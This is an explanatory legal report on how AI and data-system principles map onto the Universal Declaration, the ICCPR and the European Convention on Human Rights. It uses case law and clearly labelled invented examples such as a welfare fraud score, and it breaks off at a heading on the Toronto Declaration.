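# How human-rights principles for AI and data-intensive systems map onto the Universal Declaration, the ICCPR and the European Convention on Human Rights

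## The three human-rights instruments and the principles proposed for AI

Human-rights law requires states to treat every person within their power in certain ways, whatever that person's nationality. The three instruments covered here are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) of 1948, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, or the Covenant) of 1966. Over the past decade, governments, companies and international organisations have published lists of principles for artificial intelligence, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. Some of them present these principles as applications of existing rights. *AI governance and human rights* (Jones, 2023), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, cites a review of 36 prominent lists, of which 23 referred to international human rights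 and only five used them as a framework.

The lists often cover more than what people now call AI. An algorithmic system is any software that processes data to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, whether or not it learns from examples. A data-intensive system is one that affects people by collecting and analysing large amounts of data.

### Legal force and enforcement

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration as a statement of shared standards. Hannum (2014) reports unanimous agreement that states did not regard it as legally binding at the time, and quotes Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights during the drafting: "It is not a treaty; it is not an international agreement." Customary international law binds states without a treaty, because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. According to Lawyers' Rights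 Watch Canada's *International Human Rights Law*, some scholars hold that the whole Declaration has since become customary law, while others accept this only for parts of it. On either view, the Declaration does not set up a court or committee to hear victims' complaints. Its legal influence comes mostly through later treaties. It formed the basis for two binding Covenants in 1966, as *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* recounts, and the governments that signed the European Convention described their treaty as a first step towards enforcing some of the Declaration's rights collectively.

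The ICCPR, one of those two Covenants, has been in force since 23 March 1976. It had 175 parties in March 2026, by the count in the NUS Centre for International Law's treaty database entry, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty. UNHCR explains that states must report to the Committee a year after joining and again whenever it asks, and that the Committee responds with "concluding observations". The Committee also publishes general comments, which are authoritative but non-binding interpretations of the treaty. In *General Comment No. 31* (2004), it says that the Covenant binds every branch of government at every level, and that states owe these obligations to anyone within their power or effective control, even outside their territory.

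A person can complain to the Committee only about a state that has also joined a separate treaty, the First Optional Protocol. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists 116 parties. Neither the United States nor China is among them, so nobody can bring the Committee an individual complaint against either. Complainants must first exhaust the remedies available at home. The state then has six months to respond, and the Committee issues its "views". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No 33* (2008) concedes that this work is not, as such, that of a court, but calls the views an "authoritative determination" by the organ that the Covenant set up to interpret it. Some governments have still rejected those views, a few after arguing their case in full. Many European states have also entered reservations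 that stop the Committee from hearing a complaint which another international body has already examined, so someone who loses in Strasbourg often cannot try again before the UN.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets the European Convention and decides cases under it. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) binds the 46 member states of the Council, which is separate from the European Union. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation claiming to be the victim of a violation by one of these states can apply to the Court, after exhausting domestic remedies and within four months of the final domestic decision. If the Court finds a violation and national law allows only partial reparation, it can award "just satisfaction", usually money. Article 46 requires the losing state to abide by the judgment,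 and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises compliance. For a victim, this system is much stronger than the other two, but the defendant must be a state, so a victim cannot sue a software company there.

### Absolute rights, qualified rights and the test for an interference

A few rights are absolute, meaning they have no exceptions. One is Article 3 of the European Convention, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in a single unqualified sentence and cannot be suspended even in an emergency. In the Covenant, the right to hold opinions is also absolute, and it bears on systems designed to influence people. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) interprets it as a right that admits "no exception or restriction". Disputes about an absolute right can therefore only be about what it covers, which is uncertain for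 the right to hold opinions. Jones observes that people largely took freedom of thought and opinion for granted until an industry of technological influence challenged them.

Most of the rights that matter for data-intensive systems are qualified, meaning that a state may limit them under certain conditions. In Articles 8 to 11 of the European Convention (private life, religion, expression, assembly), the first paragraph grants the right and the second sets the conditions for limiting it. Other articles are harder to classify. Article 5, on liberty, permits only the kinds of detention it lists. Article 2, on life, still applies in a national emergency, except to deaths from lawful acts of war, but it allows force that is "absolutely necessary" in defence against violence.

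An act that limits a right is called an interference. An invented case illustrates how a court decides whether an interference is justified. Police install facial-recognition cameras at a railway station to find twelve people wanted for robbery, and they keep the face data of all other passengers for a year. The steps below follow the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials.

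1. Is there an interference at all? Article 8 covers the collection and processing of personal data, so the answer is yes for every passenger, wanted or not.
2. Is it lawful? The police need a basis in domestic law that the public can find, that lets people foresee when the police may scan them, and that comes with safeguards against arbitrary use. If the police can point only to a vague general duty to keep order, the government may lose here.
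3. Does it pursue a legitimate aim? Article 8 lists the permitted ones. The prevention of crime is on the list, and the government passes.
4. Is it necessary in a democratic society? The measure must answer a pressing social need, be proportionate to the aim and use the least restrictive means. The search for twelve suspects might survive this. The year of storage probably would not, since the police could delete the data of everyone who does not match.

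The test under the Covenant is similar. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that no restriction may impair the essence of a right, and that the state must demonstrate that a restriction is necessary.

The invented case also shows why a qualified right seldom leads to a flat ban. Campaign groups such as the British organisation Liberty hold that facial recognition breaches everyone's rights and call for a prohibition. Jones disagrees. She reads human-rights law as allowing the technology where its operators constrain it properly and have good reasons of safety or security. She uses the same balancing procedure to answer advocates of AI ethics who find human rights too vague to help when values conflict. Her answer is fair as far as procedure goes, because courts ask these questions in a known order and explain their answers, which people who write ethics codes do not have to do. But the fourth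 step requires judgement, and two competent courts could reach different conclusions about the same cameras.

### Duties to protect, room for states and changing interpretation

A state can violate a right by failing to act as well as by doing harm itself. A positive obligation is a state's duty to act to protect a right, including against private parties. These obligations are how human-rights law reaches companies that cannot themselves be defendants. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that the Covenant has no direct effect between private parties, but that a state may violate it by failing to take due care to prevent, punish, investigate or redress private harm. It mentions work and housing as fields in which states must protect people from discrimination. So if landlords use scoring software that rejects tenants of one ethnic group, the complaint is against the state that allowed it.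 The Strasbourg Court has developed similar duties, and the Council of Europe handbook infers from them that states may have to assess the risks of AI systems and take measures to reduce them. Companies' own obligations are less settled.

The margin of appreciation is the discretion that the Strasbourg Court leaves to national authorities in applying the European Convention, on the reasoning that they know local needs better than an international court does. The treaty's preamble has mentioned the margin since August 2021. According to Jones, states have no margin over torture or slavery, a narrow one over general bans on protest, and a wider one over penalties for protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life. But in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about biometric data, the Court held that a state claiming a pioneer role in developing new technologies "bears special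 responsibility" for striking the right balance.

Jones writes that the margin of appreciation has a similar effect in the UN system. For freedom of expression at least, that is hard to reconcile with the UN Human Rights Committee's 2011 position. The Committee refused to assess the scope of this freedom by a margin of appreciation, and it requires a state to show the precise nature of the threat it relies on to justify a restriction. The same restriction on an online platform could therefore face stricter review by the Committee under the Covenant than by the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention, although the Committee has weaker powers.

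The Strasbourg Court also treats the European Convention as a "living instrument", to be read in light of present-day conditions. This approach, which the Court has used since *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* in 1978, explains how a text from 1950 came to cover intercepted emails and stored fingerprints. Mattias Guyomar, the Court's president, told a conference on digital justice in November 2026 that the treaty must stay faithful to its foundations and attentive to a changing world (European Court of Human Rights, *President delivers closing remarks at conference on digital justice and fundamental rights*, 2026). The doctrine gives lawyers good reason to expect that the Convention will apply to new systems, but it does not settle how far. According to the Council of Europe handbook, the Court has so far given only limited guidance on AI.

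### The principles and what they mean

An AI principle is a general requirement proposed for AI or algorithmic systems. The wording varies, but the same principles recur.

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Operators collect and use personal data lawfully, for a stated purpose, and take no more than they need |
| Equality or fairness | The system does not disadvantage people without justification because of traits such as sex or ethnicity, directly or through stand-ins such as postcodes |
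| Transparency | People can find out how a system works in general, what data went into it and how its operators govern it |
| Explainability | Someone can give understandable reasons for a particular output |
| Human oversight | A person can review the system's output, before or after it takes effect, and overrule it |
| Accountability and remedy | An identifiable person or body answers for the system's effects, and those it harms can challenge them and obtain redress |
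| Safety and reliability | The system works as intended in the conditions it will meet, without causing harm |
| Dignity and autonomy | Those who build and use the system treat people as more than data points and leave them control over their own choices |

These requirements can be weaker than they look. The Council of Europe handbook follows the drafters of the Framework Convention (the organisation's 2024 treaty on AI) in defining explainability as the capacity to give sufficiently understandable explanations "subject to technical feasibility". By contrast, Article 5 of the European Convention requires the police to promptly tell anyone they arrest why, with no exception for reasons that are technically hard to extract.

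### Mapping a principle onto an article

To map a principle onto an article is to claim that the principle follows from the article, or that the article protects it. These claims matter because, as Jones points out, courts do not award remedies for breaches of ethics. An injured person can plead the article if one supports the principle, but otherwise must depend on some other law or on the goodwill of whoever adopted the principle.

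A link is settled when the article's own words support it, or when a court or treaty body has applied the article to that kind of system. For example, the link between privacy and facial recognition is settled under Article 8 of the European Convention, since the Strasbourg Court ruled on the technology in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). A link is inferred when someone draws it by analogy from rulings or comments about other matters. Jones treats explainability and human involvement in roughly this way. She writes that lawyers do not usually count them as elements of human rights, but might find them in existing requirements that people receive reasons for decisions about them, can contest those decisions and can secure a remedy. A link is missing when no article of the three instruments clearly supports the principle. This is likely true of a demand that all software be accurate, whether or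 not its errors affect anyone's rights.

Shared vocabulary does not reliably show that a human-rights instrument supports an AI principle. In its 2011 comment on free expression, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that free expression is a necessary condition for "transparency and accountability" in general. A drafter could quote that phrase in support of an AI principle, but a right to see how an algorithm works would need further argument.

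In litigation, the grade affects what an applicant must establish first. If the link is settled, the applicant has to prove the facts, and the government then has to justify the interference. If the link is inferred, the applicant must first persuade the judges that the article applies at all, and can lose before anyone examines the software. Each grade applies only to a particular use under a particular instrument. The ruling on facial recognition, for example, does not settle how Article 8 applies to software that ranks job applicants, and it does not bind the UN Committee. The grade also does not measure enforceability. Victims have nowhere to file a claim under the Universal Declaration, even when the link rests on its plain words.

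The evidence for these links varies in strength. The wording of the articles establishes the core of each right, but wording from 1950 or 1966 rarely settles how the right applies to software. Declarations and explanatory documents on AI show where their drafters believed a principle came from, but they cannot bind a court, and drafters who want authority for a new list have a motive to trace it to older rights. General comments and other readings by UN bodies carry more weight. Coliver, in *Article 19*, expected the 2011 comment to count heavily with courts, above all in the Middle East and Asia, which had no regional human-rights court. Judgments are the best evidence, though each binds only the state in the case and covers only the complaint brought.

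Practical assessments and tests provide a different kind of evidence. Auditors have used the articles as a checklist for examining systems, and developers have used them as training material for language models. If these uses work, they show that engineers can use the articles as standards, but they don't settle whether the law requires anyone to do so. Legal theorists can show that no existing article covers a principle, or develop the reasoning for interpreting an article to include it. That reasoning remains a proposal until a court adopts it.

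## What the wording of the articles covers

Any mapping should start with the wording of the articles, because a lawyer who can point to the words does not need an analogy. The wording is old, and the most modern technology mentioned in the main text of the European Convention is television, which Article 10 allows states to license.

The European Convention consists of a 1950 treaty and a series of later protocols, which bind only the states that ratify them. Protocol 1, of 1952, adds rights to property, education and free elections. Protocol 12, of 2000, adds a general ban on discrimination. By contrast, a state that joins the Covenant accepts all its articles at once unless it enters a reservation.

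By wording alone, the principles and the articles pair up as follows.

| AI principle (nearest right) | UDHR | ICCPR | ECHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Art. 12 | Art. 17 | Art. 8 |
| Equality or fairness | Art. 7 | Art. 26; also Art. 2(1), for Covenant rights only | Art. 14, for Convention rights only; Protocol 12 in states that ratified it |
| Accountability and remedy | Art. 8 | Art. 2(3) | Art. 13 |
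| Chance to contest a decision (fair hearing) | Art. 10 | Art. 14 | Art. 6 |
| Transparency (expression and information) | Art. 19, with the word "seek" | Art. 19(2), with the word "seek" | Art. 10, without it |
| Autonomy (thought and opinion) | Arts. 18, 19 | Arts. 18, 19(1) | Arts. 9, 10 |
| Freedom to gather and organise | Art. 20 | Arts. 21, 22 | Art. 11 |
| Safety (life) | Art. 3 | Art. 6 | Art. 2 |
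| Fair elections | Art. 21 | Art. 25 | Protocol 1, Art. 3, for the legislature only |
| Shared benefits (social security, work, rest, living standards, education, culture, science) | Arts. 22 to 27 | Only trade unions (Art. 22) and minority culture (Art. 27) | Only trade unions (Art. 11) and education (Protocol 1, Art. 2) |
| Dignity | Preamble; Arts. 1, 22, 23 | Preamble; Art. 10, for detainees only | No article |
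| Explainability | None | Only reasons for arrest (Art. 9) and details of a criminal charge (Art. 14) | Only reasons for arrest (Art. 5) and details of a criminal charge (Art. 6) |
| Human oversight | None | No general rule | No general rule |

Several of these principles match their paired rights only loosely. The right to life is the closest match for a principle of safety, but most software failures are not fatal. Privacy, equality and remedy match much better, though the three texts differ even on these rights, and some of the differences could determine the outcome of a case.

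### Privacy

The Declaration bans "arbitrary" interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 17 of the Covenant bans "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with them. If an official reads a benefit claimant's emails without any authority in domestic law, the interference is unlawful and the state has violated Article 17. If a statute allows it, the state violates the article only if the interference is arbitrary, and the article does not list acceptable reasons for interference.

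Article 8 of the European Convention allows a public authority to interfere with private life only for the sake of national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, health or morals, or the rights of others. Article 18 forbids states to use a permitted restriction for any other purpose, and the Covenant has no equivalent rule. If a ministry profiled journalists because they embarrassed the minister, the government would have to show under the European Convention that the profiling served one of the listed aims. Under the Covenant, the journalists' whole case would depend on persuading the UN Human Rights Committee that the profiling was "arbitrary", though they would probably succeed.

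The list makes little difference for most algorithmic systems. Software that looks for benefit fraud, for example, serves the economic well-being of the country, so the dispute will be about necessity.

In other respects the Covenant's wording is broader. Article 8 of the European Convention restricts interference "by a public authority". Article 17 of the Covenant does not specify who is interfering, and it gives everyone a right to "the protection of the law" against it. This seems to require states to legislate against intrusion by private data brokers as well as to restrain the police. The Strasbourg Court reaches a similar result through positive obligations. Article 17 also covers unlawful attacks on honour and reputation. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a named man, that wording covers his complaint, whereas under Article 8 he must first argue that his private life includes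 his reputation.

None of the three privacy articles mentions personal data. The Strasbourg Court extended Article 8 to cover it by interpreting the words "private life". The Council of Europe handbook on AI classifies even names and IP addresses as personal data.

### Information, opinion and thought

Article 19 of the Declaration and Article 19 of the Covenant both protect a freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. Article 10 of the European Convention protects only the freedom to "receive and impart" it. If a newspaper asks a ministry for the error rates of its risk-scoring software and the ministry refuses, the editors can argue under the Covenant that the refusal restricted their freedom to seek information. Under Article 10, the ministry can reply that it has not stopped anyone from receiving information from a willing source. The Strasbourg Court narrowed this gap in *Magyar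 Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), where it accepted that a refusal can breach Article 10 if the applicant needs the information to exercise free expression. The ruling helps journalists and campaign groups more than it helps a private person who wants to understand a decision about herself.

Even the word "seek" in Article 19 protects only the search for information that exists. If a ministry has bought a system whose outputs its own staff cannot explain, the article does not plainly require the ministry to produce an explanation.

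The texts also differ on the right to hold opinions. The Covenant makes this right absolute by giving it a separate paragraph and allowing restrictions only on the next one, which covers expression. The European Convention puts holding and expressing opinions in one sentence, then allows restrictions on "these freedoms". Read literally, it lets a state restrict the right to hold an opinion. The Covenant's wording would therefore better support a complaint about a system that covertly manipulates opinions.

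The treaties differ less on freedom of thought. Both allow limits only on the manifestation of religion or belief, so neither allows limits on a person's inner thoughts. But Article 18 of the Covenant also forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief, and states cannot suspend that article in an emergency. The European Convention does not list Article 9 among the rights that states cannot suspend in an emergency.

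### Hearings and remedies

All three instruments guarantee a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. All three cover criminal charges, but they differ on which other disputes qualify. The Declaration covers the determination of a person's "rights and obligations", the Covenant adds the words "in a suit at law", and the European Convention covers "civil" rights and obligations. Under either treaty, a person who wants to contest an automated decision must therefore show that the dispute falls within that treaty's wording. The hearing comes after the decision, and the right to it does not on its face regulate how an office or its software reached that decision.

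The articles on remedies are narrower than the AI principle of accountability. Article 8 of the Declaration provides for a remedy from national tribunals for violations of fundamental rights granted by the constitution or by law. Article 2(3) of the Covenant and Article 13 of the European Convention provide for one for violations of the rights in those treaties. If a navigation app sends someone to the wrong airport, a faulty algorithm has harmed her, but nobody has violated her human rights, so she has no right to a remedy under either treaty.

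The treaties also differ over who must provide the remedy. The Covenant commits states to "develop the possibilities of judicial remedy" and to enforce any remedy an authority grants. The European Convention requires only "a national authority". According to the Council of Europe handbook, that can be an ombudsman or a parliamentary commission if it is independent and offers procedural safeguards. A court may be essential for complaints about secret surveillance.

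### Social rights, elections and dignity

Articles 22 to 27 of the Declaration cover social security, work, rest, an adequate standard of living, education, and a share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Writers who want AI to benefit everyone can quote these articles almost word for word. The ICCPR contains hardly any of these rights because the UN put them in its other 1966 Covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights. In Europe, most of them are in a separate treaty, the European Social Charter. According to the Council of Europe handbook, 42 of the organisation's 46 member states are parties to a version of that charter, and its monitoring committee's decisions are authoritative but not legally binding.

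The ICCPR mentions science once. Article 7, which bans torture and cruel treatment, adds a sentence saying that nobody may undergo "medical or scientific experimentation" without free consent. That sentence might cover a hospital that tried out an unproven diagnostic model on patients without telling them. It almost certainly would not cover a website that tests two versions of its recommendations on its users, because the opening words "in particular" make such experimentation an example of the cruel treatment that the article bans. Article 3 of the European Convention has no such sentence.

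Article 25 of the Covenant gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine elections that guarantee "the free expression of the will of the electors". Article 3 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention has a similar phrase about free expression but applies it to "the choice of the legislature". If someone spreads fabricated videos throughout a presidential campaign, then of the two, only the Covenant's wording covers that election.

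The Declaration and the European Convention differ most in their wording on dignity. The word is in the opening line of the Declaration's preamble and again in Article 1, under which all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. The Covenant's preamble derives all its rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person", but among its operative articles only Article 10, on the treatment of detainees, uses the word. The 1950 text of the European Convention does not include it, though it appears in the preamble to Protocol 13 (2002), which abolished the death penalty in all circumstances.

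The Strasbourg Court has nonetheless held, in a passage the handbook quotes, that respect for dignity is part of "the very essence of the Convention". Judges can use that idea to interpret the Convention's articles. But an applicant who objects that a system reduced her to a data point has to rely on an article such as Article 3, on degrading treatment, or Article 8, and not on dignity alone.

### Equality and Protocol 12

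Article 26 of the Covenant declares all persons equal before the law and requires the law to "prohibit any discrimination", whether or not another right is involved. Article 14 of the European Convention bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of "the rights and freedoms set forth in this Convention". An applicant need not prove a breach of another article, but the facts must fall within the area another article covers, which the Court calls its "ambit". If they do not, the Court cannot consider the discrimination, however blatant it is.

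Protocol 12 removes this condition. It covers "any right set forth by law", which includes rights that exist only in national law, and it separately forbids public authorities to discriminate. By the April 2026 count in the Council of Europe handbook, only 20 member states had ratified it, so people in the other 26 have to rely on Article 14.

Article 7 of the Universal Declaration entitles everyone to equal protection of the law and to protection against discrimination "in violation of this Declaration". The second protection is tied to the rights in the Declaration, but it is still broad because those rights include social security and work.

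Article 26 of the Covenant, Article 14 of the European Convention and Protocol 12 all have open lists of forbidden grounds for discrimination, which give sex, race, religion and several others as examples and end with "other status". None names disability, age or sexual orientation, but the Strasbourg Court has since accepted all three under "other status". The articles also do not define discrimination. The idea of indirect discrimination comes from case law and covers seemingly neutral rules that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage. This idea matters for software because, as the handbook points out, postcodes and spending habits can act as proxies for ethnicity, gender or wealth.

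### A welfare fraud score under the three instruments

A single invented case illustrates these differences. A city welfare office uses software that gives every unemployment claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Living in any of six postcodes adds 15 points. When a score exceeds 70, the office stops the payments for eight weeks while an inspector checks the file. Ana lives in one of the six postcodes and scores 78. A man across the street, in a different postcode, has an otherwise identical file, scores 63 and keeps his payments. The office writes to Ana that it has selected her claim for review, but gives no reasons. Most residents of the six postcodes have foreign parents, although the software does not use ethnicity as an input.

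The wording of the Universal Declaration covers almost everything in Ana's case, but no body exists to hear a claim under it. Article 7 covers the unequal treatment, Article 12 the use of her data, Articles 22 and 25 her security in unemployment, and Article 8 a remedy.

Under the Covenant, her best argument is Article 26, because of the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *S. W. M. Broeks v. The Netherlands* (1987). Mrs Broeks, a Dutch nurse, lost her job through disability. In 1980 the authorities stopped her unemployment payments under a law that excluded married women unless they were the family's breadwinner or permanently separated. Married men did not have to prove that they were breadwinners. An unemployed computer operator in Amsterdam lost her benefit under the same law, and the Committee decided her case, *F. H. Zwaan-de Vries v. the Netherlands* (1987), on the same day with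 almost identical reasoning.

The Dutch government argued that the Committee should not hear either complaint. It said that social security fell under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose drafters had deliberately given individuals no way to complain. The government was ready to accept a complaint about discrimination in taxation, but not one about benefits. Mrs Broeks replied that Article 26 of the ICCPR would be superfluous if it protected only the rights in that Covenant, since Article 2(1) already did that. She could also point to the government's own statement, made when it asked parliament to approve the ICCPR, that Article 26 applied to areas the Covenant did not otherwise cover. The government had based this on the difference in wording between Article 26 and Article 14 of the European Convention.

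The Human Rights Committee agreed with her. It found the drafting records inconclusive and relied on the ordinary meaning of Article 26, which it read as forbidding discrimination "in any field regulated and protected by public authorities". On this reading, a state does not have to provide unemployment benefits, but if it does, it must distribute them without discrimination. The Committee allowed differences based on "reasonable and objective criteria", but held that the breadwinner rule did not meet that standard. According to ESCR-Net's *F. H. Zwaan-de Vries v. the Netherlands*, a summary of the companion case, the decision in that case became the basis for the Committee's general comment on discrimination.

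Ana can therefore challenge the unequal treatment without showing that unemployment benefit is a right under the Covenant. In the Dutch cases, the Committee found a violation while accepting that the government had not meant to discriminate, so she does not have to prove that a programmer was prejudiced. The Committee also concluded that a distinction in the law that appeared to be one of marital status was "in fact one of sex". Ana could similarly argue that a distinction by postcode is in fact one of ethnic origin.

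Her case is still harder than theirs because the Dutch law named married women, while a postcode does not name any group. She would need figures on who lives there and a tribunal willing to accept statistics as proof. The office would say that its inspectors had found more fraud in the six postcodes. That would be an objective criterion if they had searched equally hard everywhere, but if they had spent years checking mainly those postcodes, the fraud figures would partly reflect where they had looked.

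The Committee also rejects some complaints. *III. Jurisprudence*, a collection of extracts from its decisions, includes another Dutch benefit case, in which Mr Danning complained that he received less than a married man because he lived with his partner outside marriage. The Committee found no discrimination, reasoning that unmarried couples have not taken on all the legal duties of married couples. A person can bring a benefit complaint under Article 26, but the state may still be able to justify the difference in treatment. Ana can complain to the Committee only if her state has joined the First Optional Protocol.

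Under the European Convention, Ana has to link her Article 14 claim to another right, usually property. The Strasbourg Court treats many benefit claims under national law as "possessions" within Protocol 1, and since *Stec and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2005) it has applied Article 14 to such benefits even though states do not have to provide them. The link is likely to succeed in a state that has ratified Protocol 1, in which case the difference between Article 26 and Article 14 has little practical effect.

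Switzerland has not ratified Protocol 1, so the outcome of the European Court of Human Rights' *Beeler v. Switzerland* (2022) depended on which article covered the claim. A widower who had left work to look after his children lost his survivor's pension when the younger one came of age, whereas a widow would have kept hers. According to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, the government argued that such benefits ordinarily came under Protocol 1, not Article 8. The Court held that the pension came within the family-life part of Article 8, applied Article 14, and found discrimination. The vote was 12 to 5, according to the Court's press release, *Legislation providing for termination of widower's pension* (2022).

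The dissenting judges accepted that the Swiss rule might well be outdated, but disputed that the Court could examine it. Kjølbro, Kucsko-Stadlmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Affaire Beeler c. Suisse*, objected that Switzerland had stayed out of Protocol 1 largely to keep its welfare system away from the Court, and that the majority had got round that decision. They also found the majority's test far too vague. The test was whether a benefit aims to promote family life and "necessarily" affects how the family organises it, and they pointed out that almost any income does the latter. The 17 judges had to decide whether the Court could examine the rule before they could compare a widower with a widow, whereas the UN Committee would have begun with that comparison under Article 26.

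If Ana lived in Switzerland and had no children, she would struggle to show that her unemployment benefit promoted family life. She might do better to argue that the score processes her personal data, which brings the facts within private life whatever the benefit is for. The wording and the data cases reasonably support that argument. But Kjølbro and colleagues expected the *Beeler* reasoning to spread from family life to private life, and they clearly disliked the prospect. They were also uneasy about a wide reading of "other status", which could turn Article 14 into a general rule of equal treatment. An objection to postcodes alone, with no claim about ethnicity, would raise the same concern.

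In the 20 states that have ratified Protocol 12, she can avoid all this, because a statutory benefit is a "right set forth by law".

Once the Court reaches the comparison, the ground of discrimination affects how strictly it reviews the scheme. According to the Council of Europe handbook, the Court generally respects national choices in social policy unless they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". For distinctions by race, sex, nationality or disability, it demands "very weighty reasons". If Ana proves only that the office treats postcodes differently, the lenient standard probably applies and she may well lose. If she proves that the postcodes stand in for ethnic origin, the office will need a much stronger justification. She could instead challenge the data processing under Article 8 alone. Claimants did this successfully in a Dutch court in 2020 against SyRI, a real system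 for detecting welfare fraud.

The lack of reasons is the weakest part of her case under all three instruments, because none of their articles requires a welfare office to explain a decision. The handbook argues that a person who gets no explanation may be unable to appeal, and so lose her right to an effective remedy. This is sensible, but it is an inference from Article 13 of the European Convention, and it helps only someone who already has an arguable complaint under another article.

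### Principles that no article names

No article is devoted to explainability, though the ICCPR and the European Convention both require that people be given reasons for an arrest and details of a criminal charge. Article 45 of the European Convention requires reasons for judgments, but it binds only the Strasbourg Court. Article 52 uses the word "explanation", but for what a state must give the Council of Europe's Secretary General about how its own law gives effect to the Convention. None of these provisions covers a person refused a loan by a bank's software.

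The articles also don't require a human to make a decision or be able to overrule a machine. The closest wording concerns detention and expulsion. Both treaties require the police to bring anyone they detain on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer". Article 13 of the Covenant allows a foreigner facing expulsion to put her case to the competent authority or to "a person or persons especially designated" by it, unless compelling reasons of national security prevent this. The drafters presumably took human decision-makers for granted. A lawyer could argue that this assumption is part of what the articles mean, but could equally conclude that the drafters never considered the matter.

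The Covenant and the European Convention also contain no general right to accurate records or reliable software. They do provide compensation for some official mistakes: both give it to victims of unlawful detention, and Article 14 of the Covenant gives it to people who have served a sentence after a miscarriage of justice. But if the inspector clears Ana after eight weeks, no article entitles her to compensation merely because the score was wrong.

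## Early declarations of AI principles and the studies that compared them

None of the three instruments gives people a general right to an explanation or to a human decision, but some of the earliest lists of AI principles presented both as rights. The lists are good evidence of what their writers believed or wanted, but of existing law only where the writers traced a principle to a legal source. They did this less often than their opening paragraphs suggest.

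### The Universal Guidelines and their legal sources

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society groups, released its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels in October 2018, at an international conference of data protection regulators. The guidelines set out two rights for individuals, eight obligations for institutions and two prohibitions. Their opening paragraph refers to "fundamental rights of fairness, accountability, and transparency". The three instruments guarantee fair hearings and remedies, but they contain no rights under those names.

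The Public Voice also published an explanatory memorandum that describes the guidelines as drawing on human-rights doctrine, data protection law and ethical guidelines. The table gives any legal source the memorandum names for each guideline. The last column adds the closest wording in the three instruments.

| Guideline | What it requires | Legal source in the memorandum | Closest match in the three instruments |
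|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can learn the factors, logic and techniques behind an AI decision about them | Data protection law | Only reasons for arrest and details of a criminal charge |
| Human determination | A person makes the final decision | None | None |
| Identification | The public knows which institution is responsible | None | Remedy, by inference |
| Fairness | No unfair bias or impermissible discrimination | None | Equality |
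| Assessment and accountability | Institutions evaluate a system before using it and answer for its decisions | None | Remedy, for the second half only |
| Accuracy, reliability and validity | Institutions ensure that decisions have these qualities | None | None |
| Data quality | Institutions know where their data came from and check its quality and relevance | None | None |
| Public safety | Institutions assess and control the risks of systems that direct physical devices | None | Life, if a failure could kill |
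| Cybersecurity | Institutions secure their systems against attack | None | Privacy, by inference, if the system holds personal data |
| Ban on secret profiling | No institution keeps a secret profiling system | None | Privacy |
| Ban on unitary scoring | No national government gives people a general-purpose score | Data protection law, by analogy | Privacy, by inference |
| Termination | Institutions shut down a system that humans can no longer control | None | None |

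The memorandum therefore links two guidelines to data protection law and none to a human-rights article. Its reference list includes Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, but not the Universal Declaration, the ICCPR or the European Convention.

Of the twelve guidelines, transparency has the strongest basis in earlier law. The drafters found elements of it in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the directive before it, in Convention 108 and in the US Privacy Act. They accepted that a person may be unable to interpret the basis of a decision, but insisted that an explanation must still be possible. The guideline gives this right to "all individuals", which goes well beyond some of its sources. The Privacy Act, for instance, binds only US federal agencies.

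The guideline on human determination gives everyone the right to a final decision by a person. The memorandum weakens this right, since it says a human decision is often impractical beforehand, as with a self-driving car. In those cases, a person need only assess the outcome after the system fails. The drafters cited no law for either version of the right, although Article 22 of the GDPR already restricted some fully automated decisions.

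The memorandum could have supported its position on fairness much more strongly by citing Article 26 of the Covenant, which bans discrimination outright. Instead, it asserts that all automated systems reflect bias, that institutions must prevent only the unfair kind, and that there is "no simple answer" to what is unfair. The test of reasonable and objective criteria, which the UN Human Rights Committee applied in the Dutch benefit cases, would at least have given institutions a question to answer.

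The drafters derived three guidelines from other guidelines: data quality from accuracy, cybersecurity from public safety, and the ban on secret profiling from the duty to identify the responsible institution. They justified that duty on practical grounds, since an AI system typically holds a great deal of information about people who may not know who operates it. Because they gave no legal source for accuracy, safety or identification, the derivations add no legal authority. At least for public authorities, the ban on secret profiling could have rested directly on the right to private life, because an authority that secretly compiles profiles of people interferes with their private life in the ordinary sense of the words.

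The case against unitary scoring is the most developed. Data protection law discourages and sometimes prohibits universal identifiers because they let an institution profile someone across many areas of life. The drafters considered a unitary score worse because it also determines in advance how institutions will treat the person in all those areas. They thought that competition and regulation might restrain private scores but that nothing would restrain a government's. This is a reasonable argument for a new law, but it does not show that existing law already bans unitary scoring outright, because privacy is a qualified right.

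The two obligations that could stop a system altogether are statements of policy. Institutions should drop a project if the prior assessment reveals substantial risks, and they must terminate a system once human control is no longer possible. The memorandum bases the second obligation only on the presumption that systems must remain within human control.

The drafters wrote that the guidelines include principles "not previously found in similar policy frameworks". They also asked governments to adopt the guidelines in national law and international agreements, which suggests that existing law did not already require all twelve.

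### Equality and remedy in the Toronto Declaration

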